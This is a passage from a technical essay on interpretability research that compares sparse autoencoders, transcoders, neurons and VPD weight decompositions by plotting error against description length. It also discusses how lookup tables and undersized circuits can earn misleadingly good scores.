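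The method fails because a sampled token contains very little information about the computation that produced it. Hinton and Zemel could add the two terms for their images because describing the pixels took more bits than describing the code, but here the explanation is about a hundred times longer than the data.

Sampling more tokens at each position would change the result, because the number of bits due to errors grows with the number of samples while the length of the explanation stays the same. VPD saves about 11.4 bits per sampled token compared with the uniform guess, so it would have the smaller total at about 127 or more samples per position. But there is no reason to choose 127 samples rather than 10 or 10,000, and the choice determines how much accuracy counts relative to length, and therefore which explanation has the smaller total. Sending the full list of output probabilities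 has the same problem, because someone has to choose how precisely to state them.

An exchange rate can also exclude good explanations. Suppose three explanations have lengths of 200, 400 and 600 bits and errors of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.2. The middle one has a smaller total than the shortest only if a unit of error counts as more than about 667 bits, and a smaller total than the longest only if it counts as fewer than 400. No rate meets both conditions, so the middle one never has the smallest total. But it is the best choice for a user who can accept an error of 0.75, because it is the shortest explanation within that limit.

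A fixed error limit avoids both problems. If the limit on the cross-entropy increase is 0.35 bits per token, VPD qualifies with an increase of 0.33, while the uniform guess fails with an increase of nearly 12. The explanations that qualify are then compared by length. The user still has to choose the limit, but it directly measures how much of the network's behavior they are willing to lose, and plotting the whole frontier shows the result for every possible limit.

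### How the description language affects the ranking

All of these lengths depend on the language in which the sender writes the description. The theory that Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin founded has a well-known result about this, the invariance theorem. It concerns general-purpose programming languages, meaning those that can express any computation. Write K_A(x) for the length in bits of the shortest program in language A that prints x, and K_B(x) for the same quantity in language B. Then

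K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c,

where c depends on the two languages but not on x. The proof is short. Someone can write an interpreter for B in language A, which is a program that reads any B program and carries it out. Putting this interpreter in front of the shortest B program for x gives an A program for x, and c is the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, possibly with a different constant.

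The choice of language can change which of two explanations is shorter, even though a constant hardly matters for long data. If one explanation is shorter than another in language A, the theorem guarantees that it is also shorter in language B only if the difference is greater than the two constants added together. With interpreters of 10,000 bits in each direction, a lead of up to 20,000 bits could disappear or reverse.

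The constants can be much larger when the languages have different units built in. Leaving the dictionary out of a total amounts to using a separate language for each explanation, with that explanation's units already defined. Translating into a common language means adding the dictionary back, which takes hundreds of millions of bits for VPD. If one explanation is 50 bits per token shorter than its rival but its dictionary is 400 million bits longer, it needs 8 million tokens to make up the difference. A receiver who already has the original network has all the neurons, but not the latents or the subcomponents, so assuming such a receiver gives neurons an advantage unrelated to how well they explain the network.

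The theorem also does not apply directly to the codes that researchers use. In a general-purpose language, the sender can begin with a short program that defines a better code and then use that code for the rest of the message. A fixed formula such as L0 × (log₂ D + B) does not allow this. Naming VPD's subcomponents one by one therefore takes 1,280 more bits per token than naming them as a set, and the total difference grows with the data instead of staying below a constant.

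In the classifier example, the choice of code can easily decide which version is shorter, although Gauderis and colleagues say that their particular constants matter less than the direction of the inequality. The separated version has 56 fewer weights than the single box but six more boxes and wires, so it is shorter only if a box or wire takes fewer than about 9.3 times as many bits as a weight. At 16 bits per box or wire and 8 per weight, it is much shorter. If weights take 1 bit each and boxes and wires still take 16, the single box takes 304 bits and the separated version 344.

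Gauderis and colleagues accept that complexity depends on the interpreter's goals and prior beliefs, so they propose choosing a code that gives short descriptions to the kinds of structure people expect to find interpretable, such as sparse or low-dimensional ones. That is reasonable when searching for one kind of explanation. But when comparing different kinds of unit, it would bring back the assumption that the comparison was meant to avoid, because a code that gives short descriptions to sparse activations favors SAEs, and one that does the same for low-rank matrices favors parameter decomposition.

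No code is neutral, so it is best to report the ranking under several codes. The invented figures below compare two explanations of the same layers that have equal error. One has 64 active latents out of 16,384, and the other has 100 active subcomponents out of 5,000. The task is transmission, so the latents' dictionary includes only their output directions, which have 768 numbers each. Each subcomponent has 3,840 numbers, and every number in either dictionary takes 16 bits.

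| What the code includes | Latents (bits per token) | Subcomponents (bits per token) | Shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, as a set | 600 | 703 | Latents |
| Names and 8-bit strengths where needed | 1,112 | 703 | Subcomponents |
| The same, plus the dictionary spread over 100,000 tokens | 3,125 | 3,775 | Latents |
| The same, plus the dictionary spread over 10 million tokens | 1,132 | 734 | Subcomponents |

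The ranking changes three times, although the two explanations stay the same. A report that gave only one row could favor either explanation, depending on the row. All four rows together show that the subcomponent explanation is shorter here when strengths count and the data set is large, and that the latent explanation is shorter otherwise. The result would be much more convincing if one explanation were shorter in every row.

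Researchers should choose the codes before they see the results, since for any explanation there is some code that makes it the shortest. Each code should apply the same rule to all units. If the receiver may compute the strengths of subcomponents from the text, a second version of the comparison should let it do the same for latents, with the encoder added to the dictionary. The receiver could then also work out which latents are active, which would change the task from transmission to prediction.

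## Drawing the frontiers: published comparisons of features, neurons and weight components

The main published comparisons of features, neurons and weight components plot error against the number of active units, connections or weights. None plots error against bits, so they can't show which kind of unit gives the shortest description. They are still the best evidence on how the kinds of unit compare, though their results depend heavily on how researchers trained and tested the decompositions.

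### Drawing a curve

Each point on the plot is one trained explanation, with its length and its error. A curve takes many such points, so every method needs a setting that trades length against error. For many SAEs and transcoders this is k, the number of latents that the encoder keeps. A TopK encoder keeps the k strongest latents on every token. A BatchTopK encoder keeps an average of k per token over a whole batch, so difficult tokens can have more. For VPD, the setting is the weight of the importance penalty during training, or the cutoff on causal importance afterwards. Researchers can then draw a frontier in five steps:

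1. Train each method at several sparsity settings and dictionary sizes.
2. Give the methods comparable budgets of text, computing power and tuning.
3. Repeat each run with several random seeds.
4. Measure length and error on the same held-out text.
5. For each method, discard every point that another of its points dominates.

Picking the best run across random seeds favors the method with more runs. If the errors of repeated runs have a standard deviation of 0.02 nats, the best of five runs will on average be about 0.023 nats better than a typical one. A fair plot uses the same number of runs for each method and shows their spread. A gap between two curves is weak evidence that the methods differ unless it is clearly larger than that spread.

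Measured points do not always form a smooth curve. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained transcoders on Pythia 160M, a small language model. One with 32 active latents raised the model's loss by 1.23 percent, and one with 64 raised it by 1.46 percent. The second has a longer description and is less accurate, so it doesn't belong on the frontier. The reversal could be noise, or it could be because the transcoders were trained to minimize squared error instead of the model's loss.

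The remaining points can be joined by straight lines or by steps. Straight lines are appropriate if the user may apply one explanation to some tokens and a second to the rest, which averages their lengths and errors but requires both dictionaries. Steps are for a user who applies a single explanation to every token, and they are the safer choice when someone has to read the result.

### Crossing curves and areas

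Where two curves cross, the ranking depends on the user's error limit. The size of the lead also depends on whether it is measured in length at equal error or in error at equal length. Suppose doubling a description from 800 to 1,600 bits lowers its error only from 0.22 to 0.20 nats. A rival with an error of 0.20 nats at 800 bits is half as long at equal error, or 0.02 nats more accurate at equal length. The first sounds far more impressive, so it is best to give both gaps where curves are nearly flat.

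An area under the curve reduces the whole comparison to one number. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use areas to compare methods for finding circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that is meant to account for one task. They score a circuit C by its faithfulness,

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the difference between the scores the network gives to two competing answers, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with everything disabled. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers none of the behavior, and 1 means that it matches the network.

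Each method produces circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the network's connections to all of them. The benchmark calculates two areas from the resulting curve. The integrated circuit performance ratio is the area under f, which is larger for circuits that do the task well. The integrated circuit–model distance is the area between f and 1, which grows when a circuit does the task either worse or better than the network. The distance is the better measure of an explanation, for the same reason that KL divergence is better than next-token loss.

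Both areas give little weight to small circuits because they use a linear scale of circuit size, so 80 percent of the range consists of circuits with more than a fifth of the network's connections. Suppose one method's circuits are useless below 1 percent of the connections and perfect from there on, while another's are 95 percent faithful at every size short of the full network. On the benchmark's ten sizes, the first has a distance of 0.007 and the second 0.037, so the first scores better. But the second is better for finding a circuit with 0.5 percent of the connections. On a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase in size counts equally, the average distances are 0.28 and 0.05, so the second scores better. Random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75 on the benchmark, where a method that recovers nothing until it includes the whole network would score 0.75.

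The benchmark's measure of size also affects the ranking. It counts a node, such as an attention head, as all of that node's outgoing connections. On a GPT-2 task about identifying the indirect object of a sentence, attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each part from gradients, had a distance of 0.03 when it selected connections and 0.38 when it selected nodes. Mueller and colleagues attribute the poor results of node circuits to this way of counting, since each node adds many connections. The ranking would be less lopsided if each node counted as one object, although the count would then leave out how much machinery a node contains.

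### Subcomponents against transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues made the most direct comparison of weight pieces with learned features, using their four-layer, 67-million-parameter model. They compared VPD with per-layer transcoders, which replace one MLP layer each, and with cross-layer transcoders. The transcoders used BatchTopK with about 4,000 or 32,000 latents and k between 8 and 64. They replaced all four MLP layers at once, left the attention layers unchanged and measured the increase in next-token loss.

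Because the units differ so much, the comparison uses three different counts:

- **Active units per module.** This is the number of active latents per encoder or active subcomponents per weight matrix.
- **Active units per MLP reconstruction.** This count allows for the fact that a cross-layer latent writes to several layers and that VPD uses two matrices in each MLP layer.
- **Total active parameters.** This is the number of weights inside all the active units.

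The table applies these counts to a hypothetical case in which every module has 16 active units. The figures are calculated from the sizes of the units and are not results of the experiment.

| Explanation | Per module | Per MLP reconstruction (average) | Total active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders | 16 | 16 | 98,304 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 16 | 40 | 172,032 |
| VPD | 16 | 32 | 491,520 |

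The third count is the least favorable to VPD, which has five times as many active weights as the per-layer transcoders in this case. VPD still dominated both kinds of transcoder under all three counts when the transcoders were trained in the usual way, layer by layer, so its lead did not come from counting large pieces as single units.

But VPD was trained to minimize the error in the network's output, which is close to what the test measures, while the transcoders were trained to minimize the squared error in each MLP layer's output. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this arguably made the test unfair to the transcoders.

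VPD also trained on about 26 times as many tokens as the transcoders, roughly 13 billion compared with 500 million. It's unclear how much the transcoders would have improved with more training. VPD had its very large selector too, which none of the three counts includes. The result helps someone choose between VPD and ordinary transcoders for this model, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the kind of unit.

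### The same comparison with matched training

Bushnaq and colleagues then trained new transcoders on VPD's objective, output KL divergence. They trained separate sets for the three protocols described earlier (clean-input, error-propagating and single-layer) and tested each set under all three. VPD no longer dominated the transcoders. The table gives the increase in loss, in nats, when only the MLP layers are replaced.

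| Explanation | Under its own training protocol | Under a different protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders, clean-input | 0.23 with k = 16, 0.18 with k = 32 | 2.9 to 3.5, error-propagating |
| Per-layer transcoders, error-propagating | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2, clean-input |
| Per-layer transcoders, single-layer | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99, all four layers replaced |
| VPD | Not trained for a single protocol | 0.32 to 0.42 under all three |

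With 16 active latents per layer, clean-input transcoders raised the loss by about 0.23 nats, compared with about 0.42 for VPD. The transcoders are the better choice for someone who wants an accurate account of the MLP layers and can run the original network alongside to supply their inputs. Under the error-propagating protocol, the best transcoders raised the loss by 0.32 nats, about the same as VPD at its best.

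The transcoders did much worse outside the protocol they were trained under. Their loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5 nats, so the probability of the correct token fell, on geometric average, to between 3 and 6 percent of its value in the original network. The cross-layer transcoders had the same problem. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute this to transcoders learning to correct one another's errors, and they regard VPD's larger error in some matched tests as an expected drawback of not learning such corrections.

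This explanation is plausible, since a copy of an MLP layer should respond to slightly altered inputs much as the layer itself does, and the clean-input transcoders do not. But VPD had an advantage in training. Each training step masks subcomponents in a random selection of matrices, so VPD was trained under conditions resembling both the clean-input and the error-propagating tests, while each set of transcoders was trained under only one kind of condition. A fairer test of robustness would include transcoders trained on a random mixture of protocols, with different layers replaced at each step. If they remained accurate under every protocol, the brittleness would be due to the training rather than the units.

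VPD's stable score is also weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems. Only a perfect copy should score the same whether it replaces one layer or four. An imperfect one should normally do less damage when it replaces only one. The single-layer transcoders followed this pattern, with increases of 0.13 to 0.19 for one layer and 0.56 to 0.99 for all four. VPD's increase barely changed, so it was roughly twice the transcoders' when only one layer was replaced.

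These figures are not directly comparable with VPD's results for the whole model, which come from a different test. The increase of 0.23 nats when VPD replaced all 24 matrices equals the clean-input transcoders' result on the MLP layers only by coincidence. Replacing eight MLP matrices would be unlikely to do more damage than replacing those eight and 16 others, so the tests probably also differed in some other way, such as the text used or the treatment of the remainder.

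Bushnaq and colleagues, who invented VPD, also trained the methods they compared it with. This is normal in machine learning, but it usually means that one method gets more attention than the others. The transcoders all used a single learning rate, while VPD's settings went through many rounds of tuning. The team also trained five seeds of VPD and of several kinds of transcoder, but they used those runs to check whether different seeds find the same units, not to measure the uncertainty of the curves. They deserve credit for publishing the control that removed VPD's lead, and they have released their code and training logs, so another group could repeat the comparison with equal budgets.

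### Transcoders against sparse autoencoders

VPD's competitors were all transcoders, so its results say nothing directly about SAEs. Paulo and colleagues provide a link by comparing SAEs and transcoders trained on the same MLP layers. They also introduced the skip transcoder, which adds a direct linear path from input to output:

f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂.

The matrix W_skip can reproduce whatever part of the layer is approximately linear, which leaves the latents to describe the rest. The researchers trained each model on 8 billion tokens to minimize squared error, then inserted it into the network and measured how much the network's loss increased on 500,000 tokens.

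| Model | Latents | Active latents | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 32 | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 64 | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Pythia 410M | 65,536 | 32 | 0.49% | — | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,072 | 32 | 1.50% | — | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 131,072 | 32 | 1.60% | — | 0.53% |

Skip transcoders had the smallest increase in every row. In the two rows with all three methods, plain transcoders did worse than SAEs, so the improvement came from the skip path and not from predicting the layer's output from its input. That prediction is a harder task than an SAE's, though, because an SAE receives the output it has to reconstruct.

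The methods in each row have the same number of latents and the same k, so they also need the same number of bits to name the active latents. This count omits the skip matrix, which in Pythia 160M contains 768 × 768 = 589,824 numbers and acts on every token. The 32 active latents contain 49,152 numbers, a twelfth as many. Under Bushnaq and colleagues' third count, the skip transcoder would therefore have 13 times as many active weights as the SAE. The matrix adds no bits for names, because it is always active, and it makes the dictionary only about 1 percent larger. A code that counts the dictionary once would be only slightly longer, but a reader who wants to understand the layer would have to understand a dense matrix as well as the latents.

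Paulo and colleagues claim that skip transcoders dominate SAEs on a different pair of axes, the increase in loss and an automated interpretability score. To compute the score, one language model describes a latent from examples, and another uses the description to predict where the latent is active. This frontier plots accuracy against readability and leaves out description length.

Researchers don't know the true units of an ordinary network, so they can't check whether the decomposition with the better score has found them. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model whose true units are known because it was built so that only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in an MLP layer are active on any token. The researchers tested how well SAEs and transcoders with 8,192 latents recovered these units. The transcoder did better on every measure in every configuration, with three seeds for each. To measure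 recovery, the researchers matched the true directions with the learned ones and averaged the cosine similarity. The SAE scored only between 0.365 and 0.469, where 1 is a perfect match.

This is good evidence that the rank order of transcoders and SAEs can reflect real structure, but the test suits transcoders because the layer being explained has the same basic form, with an input matrix, a sparse activation and an output matrix. The researchers partly addressed this by varying the number of active latents and the rule for choosing them, so that the transcoder's form no longer matched the layer's exactly. The transcoder still did better than the SAEs.

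### Neurons against learned features

Neurons are the easiest units to obtain because they are already in the network and need no extra training. For some years, researchers thought neurons made poor explanations. In 2024, Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced a method for building circuits from SAE latents and a subject–verb agreement benchmark that later work adopted. Comparisons of this kind found that circuits of neurons had to be much larger than circuits of latents.

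Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that these comparisons used the wrong neurons. An MLP layer computes its neurons' activations, then multiplies them by an output matrix. Earlier work had treated the coordinates of the resulting output as neurons, but each neuron affects all of those coordinates. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron's effect is spread over 4,096 coordinates, so a single cause can look like thousands of small ones.

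They tested this on sentence openings such as "The parents", after which the model should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is". For each of four sentence types, they selected a circuit using 300 pairs of sentences and tested it on 40 other pairs. They set everything outside the circuit to its average activation and calculated the same faithfulness ratio that the benchmark uses. They also measured completeness by disabling the circuit and checking how much of the behavior remained. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness score of 0. The SAEs came from Llama Scope, a public collection, and had eight latents for every coordinate of the vectors they described.

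Using real neurons instead of output coordinates made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Latents still had a modest lead under a standard attribution method. Neurons roughly tied with them when Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which estimates each unit's effect by treating the network's nonlinear steps as approximately linear. About 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Only the method for selecting units had changed between the two experiments. A circuit-size curve therefore depends on both the kind of unit and the method used to select units, and a better method can change the ranking.

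The counts in these curves also differ from L0. A circuit is one fixed list for a whole task, in which the same neuron at two token positions counts twice, whereas the units included in L0 can change with every token. The 200 neurons also explain only the choice between two verb forms, while VPD's 205 subcomponents per token have to reproduce the whole output distribution. The similar numbers therefore don't show that the two explanations are equally concise.

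The node count also excludes the connections. In a separate test, Arora and colleagues started with 1,000 neurons and needed about 100,000 connections between them to exceed 80 percent faithfulness. Specifying those 100,000 connections out of 500,000 possible ones takes about 361,000 bits, while naming 200 neurons takes fewer than 4,000.

In the more recent *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared neurons with transcoders on general text. They turned MLP layers into sparse explanations by keeping only the roughly 50 most active neurons on each token. They studied gated MLPs, in which a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and counted each sign as a separate unit.

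Without any correction, the selected neurons had a high KL divergence in Gemma 3 4B, and their squared error was worse than that of always guessing the average output. Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues had similarly found that transcoders dominate neurons on both measures. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a single linear map to correct the selected neurons' output. The KL divergence fell below that of the transcoders, but the squared error stayed well above theirs. They found the same pattern in other models.

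Which units are better therefore depends on the accuracy measure. Shabalin and Piotrowski infer that some of what transcoders reproduce has no effect on the model's behavior. The result fits this view, but the difference in training is another possible explanation. The linear map's training objective included KL divergence as well as squared error, while researchers usually train transcoders only to match a layer's output. The same mismatch gave VPD its initial lead over transcoders, but here it favors neurons. Comparing neurons with transcoders fine-tuned on KL divergence would be a better test.

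Unlike the skip matrix, the linear map need not count as an additional object. It acts only on the selected neurons' output, so it can be multiplied into the output matrix, giving each neuron a new output direction. The resulting units keep the neurons' original input weights but have learned output weights, so they fall between neurons and transcoder latents.

Transcoder latents and neurons also overlap. In 13 public transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found many latents whose input and output directions closely match those of one neuron. These latents are a minority of the dictionary but activate unusually often. In the later layers of the Gemma 3 models, they account for between 58 and 83 percent of all latent activations, with the largest share in the largest model. Comparing transcoders with neurons in those layers therefore partly means comparing neurons with approximate copies of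 them, which may be why the results are so close. In early layers the overlap is small. Transcoders also represent some narrow concepts that neurons do not. When the researchers looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder latent was most active on the right phrase in 75.6 percent of cases, and the best neuron in almost none.

Mueller and colleagues also compared SAEs with neurons by testing whether the units can isolate a concept. For example, a network adding 17 and 25 has to carry a one. The test replaces the values of the units thought to represent the carry with their values from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, and checks whether the answer changes from 42 to 32. Other tasks involve the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, or the country, continent and language of a city. For each kind of unit, the researchers trained a mask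 to choose the units that best represent the concept.

SAE latents had lower average accuracy across layers than neurons in all 16 combinations of model and concept for which the benchmark reports this measure. On multiple-choice science questions in Gemma 2 2B, replacing the units for the answer had the predicted effect 82 percent of the time with neurons and 70 percent with latents. The gap was often smaller. For a city's continent, it was 66 percent with neurons and 64 percent with latents. Latents were slightly ahead in a few cases when only the best layer was counted. A method that learned new directions for each concept usually did better than either.

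Here "neuron" means any coordinate of a hidden vector, a broader meaning than in the work on circuits. In these tasks the vectors came from the residual stream, whose coordinates have no special role in the computation, so it is surprising that neurons did so well. But the score for this part of the benchmark doesn't depend on how many units the mask selects, so neurons could do better by using hundreds of coordinates where an SAE uses a few latents. The result is evidence against the idea that SAEs isolate these concepts better, but without a measure of length it doesn't place either kind of unit on a frontier.

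Later entries to the benchmark have improved on both kinds of task. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the best circuit methods combined several techniques or removed parts whose effects were unstable. For isolating concepts, large improvements came from nonlinear methods for converting activations into features. This part of the benchmark does not penalize description length, so the complexity these methods add does not lower their scores.

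### From counts to bits

Two decompositions with the same number of active units usually need different numbers of bits to describe those units. The table gives the number of bits in a fixed-length label for one unit in each comparison. The figures for transcoders and for Gemma's neurons assume a separate list of units for each layer.

| Comparison | Kind of unit | Number to choose from | Bits per label |
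|---|---|---|---|
| Bushnaq and colleagues | Transcoder latents | 4,096 or 32,768 | 12 or 15 |
| Bushnaq and colleagues | Live subcomponents, whole model | 9,972 | 13.3 |
| Paulo and colleagues, Gemma | SAE or skip transcoder latents | 131,072 | 17 |
| Arora and colleagues | Neurons, whole model | 458,752 | 18.8 |
| Arora and colleagues | SAE latents, whole model | 1,048,576 | 20 |
| Shabalin and Piotrowski | Neurons, with separate signs | 20,480 | 14.3 |
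| Shabalin and Piotrowski | Transcoder latents | 262,144 | 18 |

Neurons compare better with transcoder latents when we count the bits needed to name the active units rather than the units themselves, because there are fewer neurons to choose from, so each name is shorter. With 50 active units in one layer of Gemma 3 4B, naming them one by one takes 716 bits for neurons and 900 for transcoder latents. To need no more bits than the neurons, a transcoder could have at most 39 active latents.

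The dictionaries differ far more. A million SAE latents for Llama 3.1 8B, each with an input and an output direction of 4,096 numbers, contain about 8.6 billion numbers, slightly more than the network itself. The circuit tests run the original network anyway, so its neurons require no additional dictionary. If the description length included the dictionary, neurons would clearly beat latents on subject–verb agreement, where the two currently tie, unless the same SAEs also explained a great many other behaviors.

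The clean-input transcoders have about half VPD's error, but it is unclear which method describes the MLP layers in fewer bits. For a transcoder explanation with 16 active latents in each of four layers, naming the latents, ignoring their order, takes about 590 bits per token if each dictionary has 4,096 latents and about 780 if it has 32,768. Adding an 8-bit strength for each latent brings the totals to about 1,100 and 1,300. VPD takes about 1,440 bits to name its active subcomponents in all 24 matrices. Only part of that is for the eight MLP matrices, but the published totals for each layer combine them with the attention matrices, so the MLP share can't be separated out.

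*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents SAEs whose output directions have fewer learned numbers than usual, and plots their accuracy for different amounts of storage. The experiments use one layer of Pythia 70M, with 4,096 latents and activation vectors of 512 coordinates. An ordinary decoder of this size has about 2.1 million learned numbers. Decoders with substantially fewer still recovered most of the network's next-token performance, although their squared error was higher. This frontier accounts for decoder storage, which counts of active units omit, but it covers only one kind of unit in one layer.

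## How a bad explanation earns a good score, and the tests that expose it

On every frontier described so far, an explanation scores well if it has a small error and either few active units or a short description of them. A decomposition can meet both conditions and still reveal nothing about how the network works.

### The lookup table

The extreme case is the decomposition mentioned earlier that has one invented component per training input, in effect a lookup table made of weights. Bushnaq and colleagues mark each component as active only on its own input. They then add a final component, equal to the original weights minus the sum of the invented ones, and mark it as inactive on every input. The components now add up to the original weights, one component is active on each training input, and the output is always correct. But the invented components depend only on the network's outputs,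 so they would be the same for any other network with those outputs, even if it computed those outputs differently.

Such a table would beat VPD on the usual scores. If it had a separate component for each of the 13.1 billion tokens VPD trained on, its error on the training text would be zero, and naming the active component would take 34 bits, compared with about 1,440 bits for VPD's active subcomponents.

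Counting the bits needed to store the dictionary exposes this version of the table. The smallest subcomponents in VPD's model take 24,576 bits each at 16 bits per number. A table that uses each component only once therefore adds at least that many bits per token, however long the text is, while VPD's dictionary adds less than 0.05 bits per token when spread over its training text. But a more compact table might still pass this test if it stored outputs instead of weights. It could list the ten most likely next tokens at each position, with an 8-bit probability for each. That takes about 240 bits per token, a sixth of what VPD needs.

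Testing on fresh text exposes both tables, because neither has an entry for it. The first table then has no active component and leaves all 24 matrices at zero. Bushnaq and colleagues found that this gives a KL divergence of about 67 nats. The fresh text must not repeat passages from the training text, since the tables would still work on those.

A parameter decomposition must also pass a test that needs no fresh text. Restoring its inactive components, wholly or partly and in any combination, should leave the output unchanged. The earlier matrix that multiplies every two-dimensional vector by 5 shows why the table fails this test. With 100 training inputs of length 1, their directions spread evenly over half a circle, the component for input x is 5xxᵀ, which correctly turns x into 5x. The 100 components add up to a matrix that multiplies by 250, so the final component has to multiply by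 −245.

If a test removes everything except the component for x, the output is exactly 5x. If the test instead keeps a random fraction of each inactive component, the other 99 contribute about 122x in total and the final one contributes anything from 0 to −245x, so the output can range from about −118x to 128x.

The same test determines whether explanations of single inputs combine into an explanation of many. If S₁ is the set of components active on x₁ and S₂ the set active on x₂, running both sets together should change neither output:

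f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁) and f(x₂ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₂).

In the example, two inputs 60 degrees apart violate this condition. With both components switched on, the matrix turns x₁ into 5x₁ + 2.5x₂ instead of 5x₁.

### Feature splitting

The matrix in the example acts on only two dimensions, so two perpendicular rank-one pieces describe it completely. The 100 components are therefore also an example of feature splitting, which here lowers the number of active units from two to one. Feature splitting is a milder fault than memorizing the training text because narrow units can still work on new inputs that resemble the old ones, but this also means that fresh text may not expose it. Restoring inactive units exposes it in a parameter decomposition, but an SAE or transcoder has no inactive weights to restore.

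A test that works for every kind of unit is to give the method more units and see whether it uses them. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with half, one, two and four times the 38,912 subcomponents of their main decomposition. All four runs ended with 6,500 to 7,000 live subcomponents and roughly the same sparsity and accuracy. When the team enlarged the transcoders' dictionaries from about 4,000 latents to about 32,000, nearly all of the added latents came into use.

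More live latents could mean that the larger transcoder had found features the smaller one missed. To check this, the team compared the units' output vectors and counted two units as a match if their cosine similarity exceeded 0.5, which is practically impossible by chance for vectors with 768 coordinates. In the smaller transcoder, 57.0 percent of live latents had more than one match in the larger one, which suggests that the larger one had split them. Only 2.7 percent of the subcomponents in the smallest VPD run had more than one match in the largest. The results were similar with cutoffs from 0.3 to 0.7.

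The 2.7 percent is weaker evidence than it looks, because a subcomponent with no match at all also counts as unsplit, and VPD runs match one another poorly. Between runs that differed only in their random seed, the closest match for a subcomponent's output vector had an average similarity of 0.48, just below the cutoff, compared with 0.81 for transcoders trained layer by layer. Calculating the percentage only among units with at least one match would be more informative. The steady number of live subcomponents is better evidence that VPD avoids splitting, because it doesn't depend on matching.

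### The six-piece circuit

A circuit for a single prediction can also get a good score with too few units. One example is the set of six subcomponents that predicted "her" after "The princess lost" in an earlier example. Bushnaq and colleagues found it by keeping the subcomponents fixed and searching for the smallest set that would still predict this word. The search ended with these six when they scored each candidate set with everything else removed, but with 150 when they also used random and adversarial masks. The table shows the probability that each circuit gives to "her", compared with 0.586 for the network itself.

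| Circuit | Unlisted pieces removed | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 subcomponents | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 subcomponents | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The small circuit would score very well on a plot of next-token loss against bits. Naming its six subcomponents and their token positions takes about 80 bits, compared with about 1,360 for the set of 150, and it predicts "her" more confidently than the whole network does. But four steps of adversarial optimization, which can alter only subcomponents outside the circuit, almost eliminate the prediction. Random masks don't reveal this problem. Using them in the search didn't prevent it either, since a circuit of 14 subcomponents found with random masks alone failed in the same way.

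The six subcomponents do describe part of how the network makes its prediction. Four of them carry information about gender from "princess" to the next position, and the other two respond to the verb and make an object pronoun more likely. The same six also predict "her" after "The lady lost", with a probability of 0.895. A circuit of six found for "The prince lost" makes the model predict "his", even when the text says "princess". The small circuit leaves out the parts of the network that keep other words from being predicted. It is enough to produce the word when the rest of the network is inactive, but the full network uses much more.

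The larger circuit also does poorly on one measure, KL divergence from the network. With the unlisted pieces removed, it gives "her" a probability that rounds to 1.000, so the divergence is at least 3.5 bits, compared with the earlier minimum of 0.46 for the six-piece circuit. Both searches rewarded a high probability for "her" rather than agreement with the network, which encouraged this overconfidence. A search that minimized KL divergence under adversarial masks would address both problems.

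Removing the unlisted pieces can hide a necessary step, as another of the team's examples shows. After "<u, v", the network gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing a few second-layer attention subcomponents that help carry information about the open bracket cuts this to 0.015. When the same subcomponents are removed from a larger circuit for this prediction and everything unlisted is absent, the probability stays at about 1.000, so the subcomponents appear to do nothing. Under adversarial masks, it falls to 0.021.

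Bushnaq and colleagues expect much of the earlier research on circuits to have this problem, because it also selects parts of a network by masking without an adversary, but they tested only circuits made of their own subcomponents. Other researchers often remove whole attention heads or neurons, which gives an adversary fewer combinations to exploit, so the problem could be less severe in their circuits.

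### VPD under a stronger adversary

The same test shows the limits of VPD's full decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues let an optimizer adjust the inactive subcomponents and measured the resulting KL divergence from the original network on 128 passages of 512 tokens each.

| Optimization steps | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

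Giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability would produce an error of at most 10.8 nats. By 160 steps, the masked network does far worse than that, even though every subcomponent that VPD marks as important is still at full strength. A longer or better search might find more harmful masks, so 40.2 is not necessarily the worst case. The team usually reduces the step size when it increases the number of steps, so other researchers need both numbers to repeat the test.

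Another decomposition, trained the same way but without the adversarial loss, had a higher next-token loss, especially when the test removed inactive subcomponents almost completely. Adversarial training therefore also improves accuracy in tests close to joint removal, the test used to measure error for the frontier.

A decomposition that withstands every mask is not necessarily better. In theoretical models of networks with more circuits than neurons, each unused circuit adds a little noise. Suppose 1,000 unused circuits each add either 0.01 or −0.01 to a token's score, with equal probability. Most of the noise cancels, so the total is around 0.3 in either direction. An adversary that removes only the negative contributions raises the total to about 5. To prevent this, the explanation would have to list all 1,000 circuits as active, although the network works almost equally well without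 any of them.

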